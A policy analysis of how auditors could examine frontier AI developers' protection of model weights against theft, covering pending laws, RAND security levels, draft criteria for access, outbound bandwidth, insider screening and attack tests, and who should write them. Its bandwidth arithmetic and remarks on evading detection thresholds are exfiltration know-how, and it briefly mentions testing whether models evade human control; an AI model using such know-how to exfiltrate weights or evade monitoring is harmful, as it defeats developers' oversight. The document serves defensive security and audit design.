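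Under the draft, these organizations would audit whether a developer complied with the law and assess whether its framework was adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A CPA firm is well suited to the compliance audit, but the adequacy assessment would be very difficult to perform as an attestation because the auditor would need a measurable definition of an acceptable level. RAND's benchmarks or a finished NIST overlay could help supply that definition for model weights.

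Trahan's later bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), treats theft more seriously than California does. Its July text counts any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or exfiltration of them, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. CBS News (2026), in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, reported that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan, which would require independent reviews. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

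Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have advanced models evaluated and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

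The White House may move faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline could create the demand that weight-security examinations have lacked. However, a safety auditor might test only whether a model helps people build weapons or evades human control, without checking who can copy its files. Developers that have to hire an auditor anyway could add weight security to the engagement at a lower cost than commissioning a separate examination.

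### Whether a CPA's report would count

None of the laws now in place treats a CPA's report as proof of compliance. In California, a developer could show the attorney general a report that it had followed its published framework, which might help it argue that it acted in good faith, but the attorney general could still investigate and disagree. The same is probably true in New York. A developer could also name the examination in its framework as one of the ways it uses outside parties, but it would then have to have the examination done.

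In the EU, providers can rely on the Code of Practice until official European standards exist. A company that follows neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. A CPA's report on the Code's security measures could be useful evidence in either case. The Commission would decide how much weight to give the report, and would probably want to see the CPA's tests as well as the opinion.

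The Great American AI Act would be stricter about who performs the work, because it counts only reviews by a licensed verification organization as audits. A SOC 2+ report would not qualify unless the CPA firm also held that licence. A licensed firm might be able to reuse the tests from its SOC 2+ examination, but it would have to perform or update them twice a year.

The EU Code's measures for unreleased models are the best official starting point for a developer that wants to commission an examination now. They directly concern the weight files, and the three large developers that signed the Code have already committed to them or to equivalents. RAND's SL3 list could supply the limits on access that the measures lack, and NIST's catalogue could supply the wording of the controls.

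## Turning a weight-security requirement into a criterion an auditor can test

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights. Whoever turns this limit into a criterion has to decide beforehand whether to count people who could give themselves permission to copy the weights, as well as those who already have it. Otherwise, if 18 people have permission and four system administrators could give it to themselves at any time, one auditor might count 18 people and pass the developer, while another might count 22 and fail it.

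RAND (2024) wrote its measures for security teams, who can fill gaps in them with their own judgement. Someone drafting audit criteria has to define the terms, supply missing numbers and decide which events count as failures. Four of RAND's requirements illustrate this work: limiting how many people and systems can access the weights, limiting outbound data, protecting against insiders, and having outsiders carry out test attacks.

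### Four requirements as draft criteria

The draft access criterion counts everyone who could make a full copy of the weights without another person's help, including by changing their own permissions. The developer in the example fails because 22 people meet that description. The draft also limits automated accounts, although RAND gives no number for them.

RAND recommends keeping the weights in "a small number of centrally managed locations", which could mean three or thirty. The draft instead requires a register of every full copy, and the auditor looks for copies that the register omits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends a similar check, in which the auditor compares a developer's list of models with training logs, model repositories and deployment systems. For weights, the auditor could also search storage systems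 for very large files missing from the register.

RAND's main insider measure at SL3 is "extensive screening every six months" for employees with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. A criterion has to list the checks that make up this screening, and it should cover contractors too. The drafter also has to confirm that the checks are legal. Thiergart and colleagues list staff monitoring in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws, as an open question for the SL5 standard.

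Screening alone could easily miss an employee who turns against the company later. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The draft therefore also sets a deadline for security staff to review colleagues' reports, and an auditor can check whether staff met it from the times on each report.

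Criteria for the attack tests are the hardest to draft. RAND wants an "extremely capable" outside team with "substantial funding". An auditor can't measure either, but can check whether the team spent 60 working days on the test and whether at least two members have found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. These checks are imperfect substitutes, since a mediocre team could pass both.

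The drafter must also decide whether a developer passes if the testers reach the weights. Failing the developer automatically would give it a reason to hire weak testers, but passing it regardless would let it leave open the route they used. In the draft, the developer passes if it closes each route within 30 days and the testers confirm this. RAND is stricter, since it wants reviewers to test each independent layer of security separately and counts the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole system.

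The criteria in the table are illustrative, and no organization has issued them. The limits of 20 people, 5% and six months (here 183 days) come from RAND, as does the condition that testers have employee credentials and access to the code. The other figures are examples.

| Source idea | Draft criterion | A control that would meet it | Evidence | What counts as a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
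| Few people and systems with access (SL3) | At no time can more than 20 people or 10 automated accounts make a full copy of an unreleased model's weights. Every full copy is on the developer's register. | Two people must approve any change to permissions, and the system refuses to exceed either limit. The storage system records each new copy in the register. | The log of every permission change; a search for copies that the register omits | A 21st person with access for any length of time; an unregistered copy |
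| Limits on outbound data (SL4) | The connections out of the systems that hold unreleased models cannot together carry more than 5% of the size of the smallest model in a year. | Hardware limits the speed of every outbound connection. | The network plan; an inspection of each limiter; a timed transfer of a test file | Any period in which the connections could carry more, even if nobody used them |
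| Measures against insiders (SL3) | Everyone with access to the weights has passed the listed checks in the past 183 days. Security staff review each report of suspicious behaviour within one working day. | The system withdraws access when a screening expires. The reporting tool alerts the officer on duty. | Screening dates for everyone with access; the times of reports and reviews; a login attempt with an expired test account | Someone who still has access on day 184; a report that waits two working days |
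| Attack tests by outsiders (SL3) | Each year, a qualified outside team with employee credentials and the source code spends at least 60 working days trying to copy a decoy weight file. The developer closes each route the team finds within 30 days. | The security chief hires the team, tracks its findings and pays for a second test of each repair. | The contract; the testers' published work; their report; the results of the second test | A test that leaves out the training cluster; a route still open on day 31 |

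The evidence should cover the whole period wherever possible. A monthly count of the people with access would miss someone who had access for a week between counts. The log of permission changes shows how many people had access on each day, as long as the people it covers cannot edit it.

Even with these definitions, the auditor has to judge whether a deviation is material. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reported that the AICPA had issued guidance on this for subjects that can't be measured entirely in numbers, such as security controls. The guidance is not binding. If a colleague's report waits two days and turns out to be harmless, the delay is probably immaterial. An unregistered copy of the newest model is almost certainly material, because it may have none of the protections that the auditor tested elsewhere.

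### The outbound limit in numbers

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and a thief controls one connection out of the system that holds them. If the developer caps that connection at 50 megabits a second, the thief needs 320,000 seconds, or about 3.7 days, to send out all the weights. If the cap is 1 megabit a second, the thief needs about 185 days. Either cap would meet a criterion that required only that "the developer limits outbound data," even though the lower one gives the developer 50 times as long to notice the theft.

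These times assume the thief uses a single channel at full speed without interruption, does not compress the files and does not carry them out on a drive. Five channels at 1 megabit a second each would cut 185 days to 37, so the draft adds all connections together. With RAND's tenfold allowance for compression and partial theft, the thief needs only 200 gigabytes.

| Total outbound speed | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send 200 gigabytes |
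|---|---|---|
| 50 megabits a second | 3.7 days | 9 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 25 kilobits a second | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's SL4 example of 5% a year, which for this model averages about 25 kilobits a second. A connection of 1 megabit a second, though slow for an office, is 40 times as fast and could carry almost twice the full weights in a year, so it would fail the draft criterion.

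RAND's SL4 limit is a percentage of the model's size and its SL5 limit is a fixed amount, so which one is stricter depends on the size of the model. SL5 allows at most 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year, to leave an isolated network by any means. The yearly amount is 30% of a 2-terabyte model, which is looser than the 5% at SL4. The two limits are equal for a 12-terabyte model, and the SL5 limit is stricter for anything larger. Because RAND's levels are cumulative, a developer at SL5 would have to meet both limits.

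The draft bases its percentage on the smallest model on the systems. If the percentage were based on a 20-terabyte model, 5% a year would be 1 terabyte, which could be the whole of a smaller model stored beside it.

At the limit of 25 kilobits a second, the connections can carry about 500 words of plain text a second, which is enough for a research team reading results but far too little for a public chatbot with millions of customers. The draft therefore covers only unreleased models, and even one of those could exceed the limit if thousands of employees used it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that bandwidth limits work only when the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and that developers otherwise need different controls. They suggest ways to reduce the traffic, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before the answers cross the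 boundary.

A released model needs a separate criterion. RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output, and an auditor could check that customers have no other way to reach the weights.

The developer also has to move finished models to the servers that will run them, and doing so over the network would exceed the bandwidth limit. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted drives for transfers this large. But the bandwidth limit doesn't control drives, so someone could bypass it by leaving with a 2-terabyte drive in a pocket. The criteria would need another rule for drives, perhaps based on RAND's requirement that several people approve each full copy.

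Even a short lapse in the limit can be serious. Suppose an engineer removes a limiter for 30 minutes to install an update, and the connection behind it runs at 10 gigabits a second. The control has worked for more than 99.99% of the year, but a thief could take all 2 terabytes of weights in 27 minutes. The auditor should treat this as material unless reliable records show how much data left during the half hour.

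### Where drafts fail as suitable criteria

An auditor can use the draft criteria only if they are measurable, complete, objective and relevant. *AT Section 101*, an attestation standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, lists the same four properties as the AICPA's standards but does not govern SOC 2 examinations.

"The developer has strong access control" fails as a criterion because it isn't measurable. One competent auditor might accept passwords and a manager's approval, while another might insist on hardware keys and a limit on how many people have access. Asking for a review, which gives less assurance than an examination, would not solve this, because the PCAOB does not allow a review when competent people using the same criteria would not reach similar results.

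Detailed audit steps don't fully make up for a vague requirement. One requirement in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is only "Establish security boundaries for agents." The guidelines add more specific steps, such as checking whether the model can plan actions and call other software, but auditors are expected to adapt these steps using professional judgement. Two auditors could adapt them differently, so a drafter should put the essential details in the criterion itself.

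"The developer's security would stop a top-tier state" is also unmeasurable, but for a different reason. Its meaning is fairly clear, but an auditor can't find out whether it is true by testing a list of controls. The auditor can confirm that every limiter works and everyone has passed screening, but a state might know of a flaw in a limiter that nobody else has found, or have an agent among the people who passed.

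The PCAOB allows auditors to report on future performance, and accepts that forecasts will vary more than hard data. An accountant examining a sales forecast can compare it with past sales and the order book. The security statement is also a prediction, but there is no comparable record of top-priority state operations against model weights, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether any system could seriously hinder one. An auditor could instead verify a much weaker statement about what happened in a test, for example that a named team spent 60 days trying to copy a decoy file and failed.

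Whether the criteria are complete depends on the conclusion they have to support. The four draft criteria do not cover the hardware supply chain, yet Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. The developer could meet all four with compromised chips. An auditor who used only these criteria to conclude that the developer "protects its weights against theft" would omit a factor that could reverse the conclusion.

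RAND likewise notes that different kinds of attack are often independent routes to the weights, so extra effort against one does not make up for a gap in another. The drafter can either add criteria or narrow the conclusion. At SL3, a supply-chain criterion could be fairly modest, such as requiring the developer to buy servers only from suppliers its security team has reviewed. At SL5, it would have to include much more, such as X-raying critical components before first use. Alternatively, the auditor could limit the conclusion to access, outbound data, insiders and attack tests, and name those subjects in the opinion.

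A criterion is not objective if the developer can get a better result by choosing what to count. If the access criterion covered only employees, the developer could move 30 engineers to a contractor and pass without making the weights any safer. It could also pass this way if it chose which cluster the outside team attacked, so the table lists omitting the training cluster as a deviation.

Some requirements are easy to measure but have little to do with theft. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines include checking that the developer signs its weight files cryptographically. Signing helps the developer notice tampering, but it doesn't make the files harder to copy. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. An auditor could easily check the team's size, but a reader would learn more from a test of what the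 team does.

Relevance also depends on the reader. ICAEW notes that criteria suitable for a report to a regulator may not suit a broader group. A government specialist would understand an outbound limit of 5% a year, but a customer might take it to mean a 5% chance of theft. If the report is for both, the criteria should explain the figure.

### Fixed values and values the developer sets

The criterion could set the same numbers for every developer, or leave blanks for each developer to fill in, as NIST's catalogue often does. According to slides from COGR, an association of US research universities, such blanks in NIST's rules for sensitive government information let organizations choose values that suit their circumstances and give assessors a specific value to check, which makes assessments more consistent.

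Auditors can consistently test each organization against the value it chose, but the results are not comparable across organizations. A developer could limit outbound data to 200% of the size of the weights per year, stay within that limit, and receive the same clean opinion as a developer with a 5% limit.

RAND observes that general security frameworks have moved from predefined levels towards letting each organization define its own requirements, so organizations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security. RAND considers this reasonable when an organization mainly bears its own losses, but a problem when its security affects society more broadly. Weight theft clearly has these broader effects, which is a good reason to predefine the values that matter most to outsiders.

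The best argument for letting developers choose is that their circumstances differ. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may need to export far more data than a team that only trains it. A staff check that is routine in one state may be illegal in another. RAND also warns that a very prescriptive framework can shift attention from an organization's particular needs to a standard list.

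Developers could also change their own values within days, while the owner of a shared standard might take a year. This speed matters more when a fixed rule becomes unhelpful than when a limit needs to be lowered. RAND's examples for SL2 include changing passwords every few months, a practice that NIST's current guidelines tell organizations not to require. A developer bound by the old rule would have to keep following it or accept a deviation. If researchers found a way to compress models much further, though, a developer could lower its outbound limit even under a shared standard, because a fixed maximum never prevents it from choosing a lower one.

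One organization can also set values for many systems. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Communications Protection (SC) Standard* (2024) combines NIST's controls with the department's own values. The standard was first issued in January 2022 and had reached version 5.3 by 2024, so centrally set values need not stay fixed for years. However, a department can direct its own staff more easily than a standards body can get competing developers to agree.

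A fixed minimum standard that developers can exceed is probably the most practical arrangement for weight security. The criteria would set the maximum number of people, the maximum share of the weights that can leave and the longest interval between screenings. Each developer could choose stricter values, which the report would state so that readers could compare them. The outbound limit already allows for some differences, because the percentage is the same for everyone but the permitted speed rises with model size.

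Both NIST and the SL5 standard leave the frequency of exfiltration tests blank. It should also have a fixed minimum, and once a quarter would be a reasonable start. Developers could still set the values that depend heavily on their own systems, such as how much unusual traffic should trigger an alert.

### Public criteria with secret thresholds

Publishing every value would help thieves. If a developer announced that it investigates whenever more than 4 megabytes leave the protected systems in an hour, a thief could avoid investigation by sending 3.9 megabytes an hour. RAND's SL4 benchmark treats details of the weight-security system as sensitive, and even at SL3 most employees should not know where the developer has placed its decoys.

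Other values are fairly safe to publish. A hardware limit of 25 kilobits a second restricts a thief just as much if they know about it, and so does a rule that two people must approve each change to permissions. Secrecy matters most for controls that detect an attack, because an attacker who knows what triggers an alert can avoid it.

The auditing rules allow a developer to keep a value secret if the drafter puts it in the control rather than the criterion. Readers need access to the criteria, but not to every control setting. A public criterion could read: "The developer investigates every hour in which outbound data exceeds an alert threshold. The threshold is no higher than 10 megabytes." The developer could set its actual threshold at 4 megabytes and show it only to the auditor.

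The auditor would check that the real threshold stayed below the public maximum all year, then test whether the security team investigated the alerts. The auditor could report that the threshold met the criterion without giving the number. The developer would also have to keep a dated, unalterable record of the threshold. Otherwise, the developer could keep the threshold above the maximum for most of the year and lower it just before the auditor arrived.

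Without a public maximum, the arrangement would be nearly worthless, because the developer could set the threshold too high to ever trigger an alert, and readers would learn only that it had followed its own secret rule. If even the maximum is too sensitive to publish, the developer can commission a restricted report for a small group, such as government officials, who are allowed to see the full criteria.

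The insider criterion can work the same way. The public text could list the types of check, such as criminal records and interviews with references, while the developer kept the interview questions and risk indicators private. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to suspend people's access when risk indicators appear, and an employee working for a foreign government would benefit greatly from knowing what they are.

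### What the auditor can conclude

Suppose a developer has met every criterion in the table. It might want to announce either of these results:

- "The controls met the listed criteria."
- "The company is at SL3."

The auditor's tests support the first statement. O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms—AT-C Standards* defines an assertion under the current attestation standards as a declaration about whether the subject matter accords with the criteria. The auditor has compared the controls with the criteria and can report the result.

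The second statement is a much stronger claim because it predicts that cybercrime groups and insiders would probably fail, and no test in the table measures that probability. The four criteria also cover only a small part of RAND's SL3 list, and RAND does not treat meeting even the whole list as proof of reaching SL3.

The CAQ, which represents US audit firms, explains that an auditor's "reasonable assurance" concerns only whether the information accords with the criteria (CAQ 2022). It doesn't mean that theft is unlikely. An auditor might be very confident that no more than 20 people could copy the weights and still not know whether one of them is a spy.

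The wording "The controls met criteria based on RAND's SL3 benchmark" could be accurate, but many readers would remember only "SL3". It would also be misleading here, because the criteria take the outbound limit from SL4 and omit most of the SL3 list. "SL3 compliant" is worse, since RAND states that its benchmarks are not a compliance regime.

A clearer opinion would name the criteria, the period and the systems: "In our opinion, the controls over the systems listed in Section 3 operated effectively throughout 2027, in all material respects, to meet weight-security criteria 1 to 4, version 1." The criteria document could add that meeting the criteria does not show whether a particular attacker would fail. Management's assertion should use the same wording as the opinion. Under the PCAOB's standard, management can't base its assertion solely on the auditor's work, so the developer would have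 to count the users and test the limiters itself before signing.

A developer could still argue in its safety policy that it has reached SL3 and cite the auditor's report as part of the evidence. It would also need evidence from outside the report, such as an assessment by security specialists of how criminal groups would attack its systems. The developer would be making this claim itself and should not suggest that the auditor had endorsed it.

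## Who would write and maintain the criteria

Somebody has to choose figures such as 20 people or 60 working days, defend them to developers who find them too strict, and change them when attackers improve. The SL5 Task Force has started doing this for RAND's highest security level. A developer that wants an examination at about SL3 has no comparable text to give its auditor, and the organizations that might write one have very different strengths.

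### What the job demands

The people who write the criteria need to know how states steal information. Someone who has dealt only with criminals might write good rules about passwords but overlook network cards with hidden backdoors. The writers also need to understand how developers work. If a limit stops researchers from doing their jobs, managers will grant exemptions, and thieves will look for the people who have them.

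Whoever writes the criteria shouldn't depend on developers for income, because looser limits save developers money. They should publish drafts for comment so that outsiders can catch errors and an auditor can more easily accept the criteria as suitable. They also have to revise the criteria often enough to keep up with attackers.

The most awkward problem is that intelligence agencies probably hold much of the best evidence about state attacks and can't publish it. RAND partly got around this by relying on experts' testimony. A drafting committee could include members with security clearances, who would read the intelligence and propose limits based on it. They might, for example, cut the yearly limit on outbound data from 5% of the weights to 2%. The new limit would be public, but commenters couldn't check the reason for it.

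Sometimes a criterion would reveal the secret information behind it. If the criteria suddenly banned one model of network card, a state exploiting that card would learn that someone had found the flaw. The criteria could instead require a developer to act on confidential notices from a named agency by the deadline in each notice. CISA already does something similar in public by requiring federal agencies to fix the software flaws on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. An auditor without a security clearance could ask the agency how many notices it had sent and whether the developer had dealt with each one in time.

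These demands conflict. Most people who know developers' systems well work for developers, and every round of public comment delays a revision. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Knows state attacks | Knows developers' systems | Independent of developers | Takes public comment | Revises quickly | Can use secret information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICPA | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Low |
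| NIST and its AI center | High | Medium | High | High | Low | High |
| SL5 Task Force | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| HITRUST | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Frontier Model Forum | Medium | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
| European standards bodies | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Low |
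| A single developer | Medium | High | None | None | High | Low |

### The AICPA's committees

The AICPA's Assurance Services Executive Committee issues the trust services criteria. According to the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), the committee can make public statements without clearance from the AICPA's council or board. It could therefore issue weight-security criteria on its own authority, and auditors would have to accept them as suitable.

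The committee's weakness is its limited knowledge of model-weight security. *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues, 2025) lists two people who have chaired the AICPA's Trust Services Working Group: Sean Linton, a partner at Eisner Advisory Group, and Chris Halterman of EY. People from audit firms know what evidence an auditor can get and which wording leads to disputes. RAND's lists badly need that skill. But an accountant is unlikely to know whether an intelligence agency could reconstruct weights from the signals a chip gives off.

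The executive committee also has a commercial role. Control Institute's glossary entry *Assurance Services Executive Committee* lists finding new service opportunities among the committee's main objectives. This gives the committee a reason to prefer criteria that many companies will pay to have examined. METR counted only twelve companies with published policies on dangerous capabilities, a tiny market compared with the thousands of companies that buy ordinary SOC 2 reports.

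Government agencies can comment on the AICPA's drafts. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, commented on the proposed attestation standards on June 30, 2026 (GAO, 2026). An agency with secret knowledge of weight theft could similarly recommend a limit without explaining it. However, those proposals drew only 23 responses. Comments on model weights would probably come mostly from developers and audit firms, with few from the people a stolen model might harm.

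### The AICPA's 2026 drafts

The AICPA is already rewriting its criteria. The 2017 criteria, with their 2022 points of focus, were still in force in August 2026, according to Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026). A draft replacement followed in October. The new AI points of focus that Umesh lists don't include model theft.

Anyone who wants the next version to address weight theft can send comments to the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). They should ask for a criterion, not just another point of focus. The AICPA would probably reject a criterion that applied to only a dozen companies, but a broader one might have a better chance. It could read, "The company keeps a register of every full copy of information whose theft could seriously harm people outside the company." This would cover model weights and,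 for example, a laboratory's data on dangerous viruses.

If the new criteria take effect on December 31, 2027, as proposed, a developer whose twelve-month examination period began that day would receive its first report under them in early 2029, unless it adopted them early.

A separate examination of weight security could become harder if the AICPA narrows the trust services criteria. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* describes an expected move to criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3 engagements. A developer that commissions a stand-alone examination may then have to rely entirely on weight-security criteria, which would need to include basics that the trust services criteria now cover, such as software updates and access reviews.

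The AICPA is also consulting on a draft update to its criteria for how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, November 17, 2026). These criteria could matter more for weights than any point of focus, because management's description sets the boundary of the examination. Commenters could ask the AICPA to require management to state whether the boundary excludes any system that holds the company's own models. A developer could still exclude its research cluster, but it would have to disclose the exclusion to readers.

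Amy Pawlicki, the AICPA vice-president who presented the October draft, will also lead the organization's work on AI coordination (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*). That may help a proposal that combines AI expertise with SOC 2 criteria, since she now has a role in both.

### The stablecoin precedent

The AICPA recently wrote criteria for a single industry, stablecoins, in two parts. The Trusted Professional's *AICPA Updates Reporting Criteria on Stablecoin Operations Controls* explains that Part I, released in 2025, covers how an issuer reports the tokens in circulation and the assets backing them at a particular time. Part II covers the issuer's controls over a period, including controls for issuing and redeeming tokens, holding the assets and managing suppliers. Part II comes with guidance for issuers and auditors.

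Model-weight criteria could follow the same order. A register of every copy of the weights on a given date resembles Part I, and criteria for access, outbound data and staff screening resemble Part II. The register would be easier to agree on because it doesn't require deciding how many people should have access. It would also be useful by itself, since a developer has to know which copies exist to protect them.

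The AICPA announced the final version of Part II on January 12, 2026, seven months after it published the draft, not counting the time spent writing the draft. Di Krupica, who manages the AICPA's work on digital assets, described the update as a response to policymakers' growing interest in how companies issue stablecoins and manage the reserves. Similarly, when the AICPA proposed its current trust services criteria in 2016, it cited growing market demand for information about cybersecurity programmes, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

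The AICPA released its stablecoin draft about a month before the GENIUS Act became law, and it could likewise start on weight security while Congress is still debating its frontier AI bills. But stablecoins were a much easier subject for accountants, because checking that an issuer holds a dollar of assets for every dollar of tokens is close to what auditors do in any financial audit. Few auditors have had to judge whether a network could withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

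### NIST and its AI center

NIST can work with people who have access to classified information. It wrote its recent incident practices with CISA and NSA, which employs leading experts on how states break into networks. NIST does not sell certificates or depend on developers for its budget. Its AI center, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, also knows some developers well. Under its earlier name, the center signed agreements in 2024 to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although those tests covered what the models could do, not how well the companies protected them.

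NIST could also supply definitions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin 2026), a NIST draft of November 9, defines terms for attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, and is intended to inform other standards. Shared terms would help auditors. For example, if a criterion used "model extraction" without defining it, a developer could address only attempts to imitate its model and ignore attempts to copy the weight files.

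NIST is less suited to setting firm limits because its catalogue leaves many values blank. The government's priorities also change quickly, as when the Commerce Department abandoned its rule on exporting weights. Criteria that depended entirely on NIST could lose their maintainer after an election or a budget cut.

### Groups close to the developers

The SL5 Task Force has the best mix of technical knowledge. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical group of 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government security specialists and data centre companies. The Task Force updated version 0.1 of its standard on June 4, about three months after publishing it. Readers can comment on each control through a form on its page.

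The Task Force would have to change some of its habits to write audit criteria. It aims to let developers reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, so it has concentrated on preparations that take years. But an SL3 examination needs criteria for measures that developers can already carry out. Auditors would also accept the criteria more readily if the Task Force set fixed comment periods and published its responses. Security leaders from the AI industry help steer the group, and outsiders would reasonably want to know how much influence those leaders have over particular limits.

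Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on the safety of frontier models. The Forum could collect facts from its members that they would not give a rival, such as how many staff need to copy weights in an ordinary month. But its members fund it and would be the companies under examination, so people outside the industry would have little reason to trust its criteria, even if they were strict.

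### Existing framework owners and European standards bodies

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) could probably publish criteria soonest, because it has a registry, guidelines for CPAs and an AI matrix that it revised within a year. It could add a short annex for companies that hold frontier models, with the fixed limits that the matrix lacks. However, it would have to recruit people who understand attacks by states. HITRUST would need the same expertise and would have to extend its AI work from deployed products to training clusters. HITRUST also restricts how others use its text, which could stop researchers from publishing detailed criticism.

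The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC write standards that can carry legal weight. A company that follows a harmonized standard under the AI Act is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A harmonized standard on weight security would therefore give developers a much stronger reason to meet its criteria than an AICPA document could. A CPA could also use the standard in a SOC 2+ examination if it was specific enough to measure compliance against.

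The European process is slow, though. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems, a different subject from frontier model weights. The two bodies have members from more than 30 countries, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to share its best information with a committee that large.

### A developer's own criteria

A developer can write its own criteria immediately. It knows where its weights are, which limits its researchers can tolerate and what has gone wrong before. But it could also set lax limits, and the auditor's check that the criteria are suitable would not prevent this.

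Such criteria would be useful mainly as a trial. If one developer published its criteria and commissioned an examination, others could see which definitions caused problems and which tests cost too much. No published SOC 2+ report has put RAND's lists to this kind of practical test. To gain credibility, a developer could have outside security specialists choose the limits and let them publish any disagreement.

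### Weak criteria and uninformed criteria

Developers are likely to argue for limits they already meet. Audit firms have an interest in criteria that a junior auditor can check from a template, because these are cheaper to examine in bulk. CPAs quoted by the Journal of Accountancy warn that a push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. A committee of developers and auditors could therefore settle on criteria that are easy to test and pass, even if no one acts in bad faith.

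Industry influence can also make the criteria stricter. A developer that has already paid for isolated networks and extensive staff screening would gain if its smaller competitors had to pay for them too. Its engineers might also sincerely regard these measures as the minimum.

The usual defence of industry involvement is that outsiders don't know enough. Cohn (2026) reports in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* that Christina Ho, a former PCAOB member, thinks the AICPA should hear more from technology companies as auditing standards evolve. RAND's report gives this argument some support, because its example quotas for researchers at SL3 conflict with its suggested yearly limit, and an engineer who ran an interface with such quotas would probably have noticed the conflict.

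RAND shows how outsiders can learn what they need to write the criteria. Its researchers consulted security staff from frontier developers but made the decisions themselves. They kept the limit of 20 people who can copy the weights, even though some experts objected to tight limits on access and a committee of developers might well have dropped the limit.

Developers' knowledge justifies consulting them, but not letting them vote on the limits. If a developer says a proposed rule would stop a training run, the committee can ask for evidence and look for another way to achieve the same protection. If it loosens a limit after a developer's comment, it should publish the reason. The committee should not exclude everyone with ties to developers, since few other people understand the systems, but members could declare their employers and recent clients.

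The committee could also check how many developers would pass the draft criteria today. If all of them would, the criteria probably describe current practice. Readers could still learn something from an examination, but it would not make any developer's weights harder to steal.

### Keeping the criteria current

The AICPA's record on revision is discouraging. It issued the draft of the current trust services criteria on September 19, 2016, a decade before the October 2026 draft, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017). Companies had to use the final version in reports on periods ending on or after December 15, 2018, according to CLA's *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks*. The first twelve-month period covered therefore began about 15 months after the draft came out. The equivalent gap for the October 2026 draft is 14 months, so the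 AICPA is working at almost the same pace.

In between, the AICPA updated only the points of focus. A weight-security standard on the same schedule would have kept its 2017 limits throughout the development of today's large language models.

Whoever writes the criteria could put the stable requirements in one document and the numbers in a separate schedule. The main document might require that the number of people who can copy the weights stay within the limit in the current schedule, and a small technical committee could update the schedule every few months. If the committee lowered the limit from 20 to 15 on July 1, the auditor would apply 20 to the first half of the year and 15 to the second. The auditor's opinion would have to name both versions of the schedule.

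The schedule would also be the easiest place to weaken the criteria unnoticed, so the committee could be allowed to tighten a value within days but required to hold a public consultation before loosening one. Developers would need time to adapt to most changes. They can withdraw a person's access in an afternoon, but a new outbound limit might require hardware that takes months to arrive.

### Dividing the work

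No single candidate meets all the demands, but two could share the work. A technical body would choose the attacker to defend against, write the controls and set their values. The AICPA, or a similar body, would turn the controls into criteria that auditors can test, then publish a draft for comment and issue the final version. This division of work is inferred from existing arrangements, not taken from a published plan for model weights.

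The AICPA already uses texts written by other organizations. According to CLA, the AICPA integrated the 2017 trust services criteria with a widely used internal control framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). This is an imperfect precedent because the AICPA is one of COSO's sponsors. STAR for AI and the AICPA's partnership with AIUC also combine a specialist's requirements with work by CPAs, although neither concerns the theft of model weights.

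The technical body would have to keep control of how strict the criteria are. For example, it might require the storage system to block any copy that lacks two approvals. An accountant might change this to require that two people approve each copy, which is easier to test from records but would let an administrator bypass the system. The AICPA's editors could propose such changes, but the technical body should have the right to reject them.

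The two bodies would also have to agree on who updates the schedule of values. If the technical body updated it alone, an auditor would have to assess whether the new values were suitable. This seems manageable when the only change is to lower a limit from 20 people to 15, since the new limit is as easy to measure as the old one.

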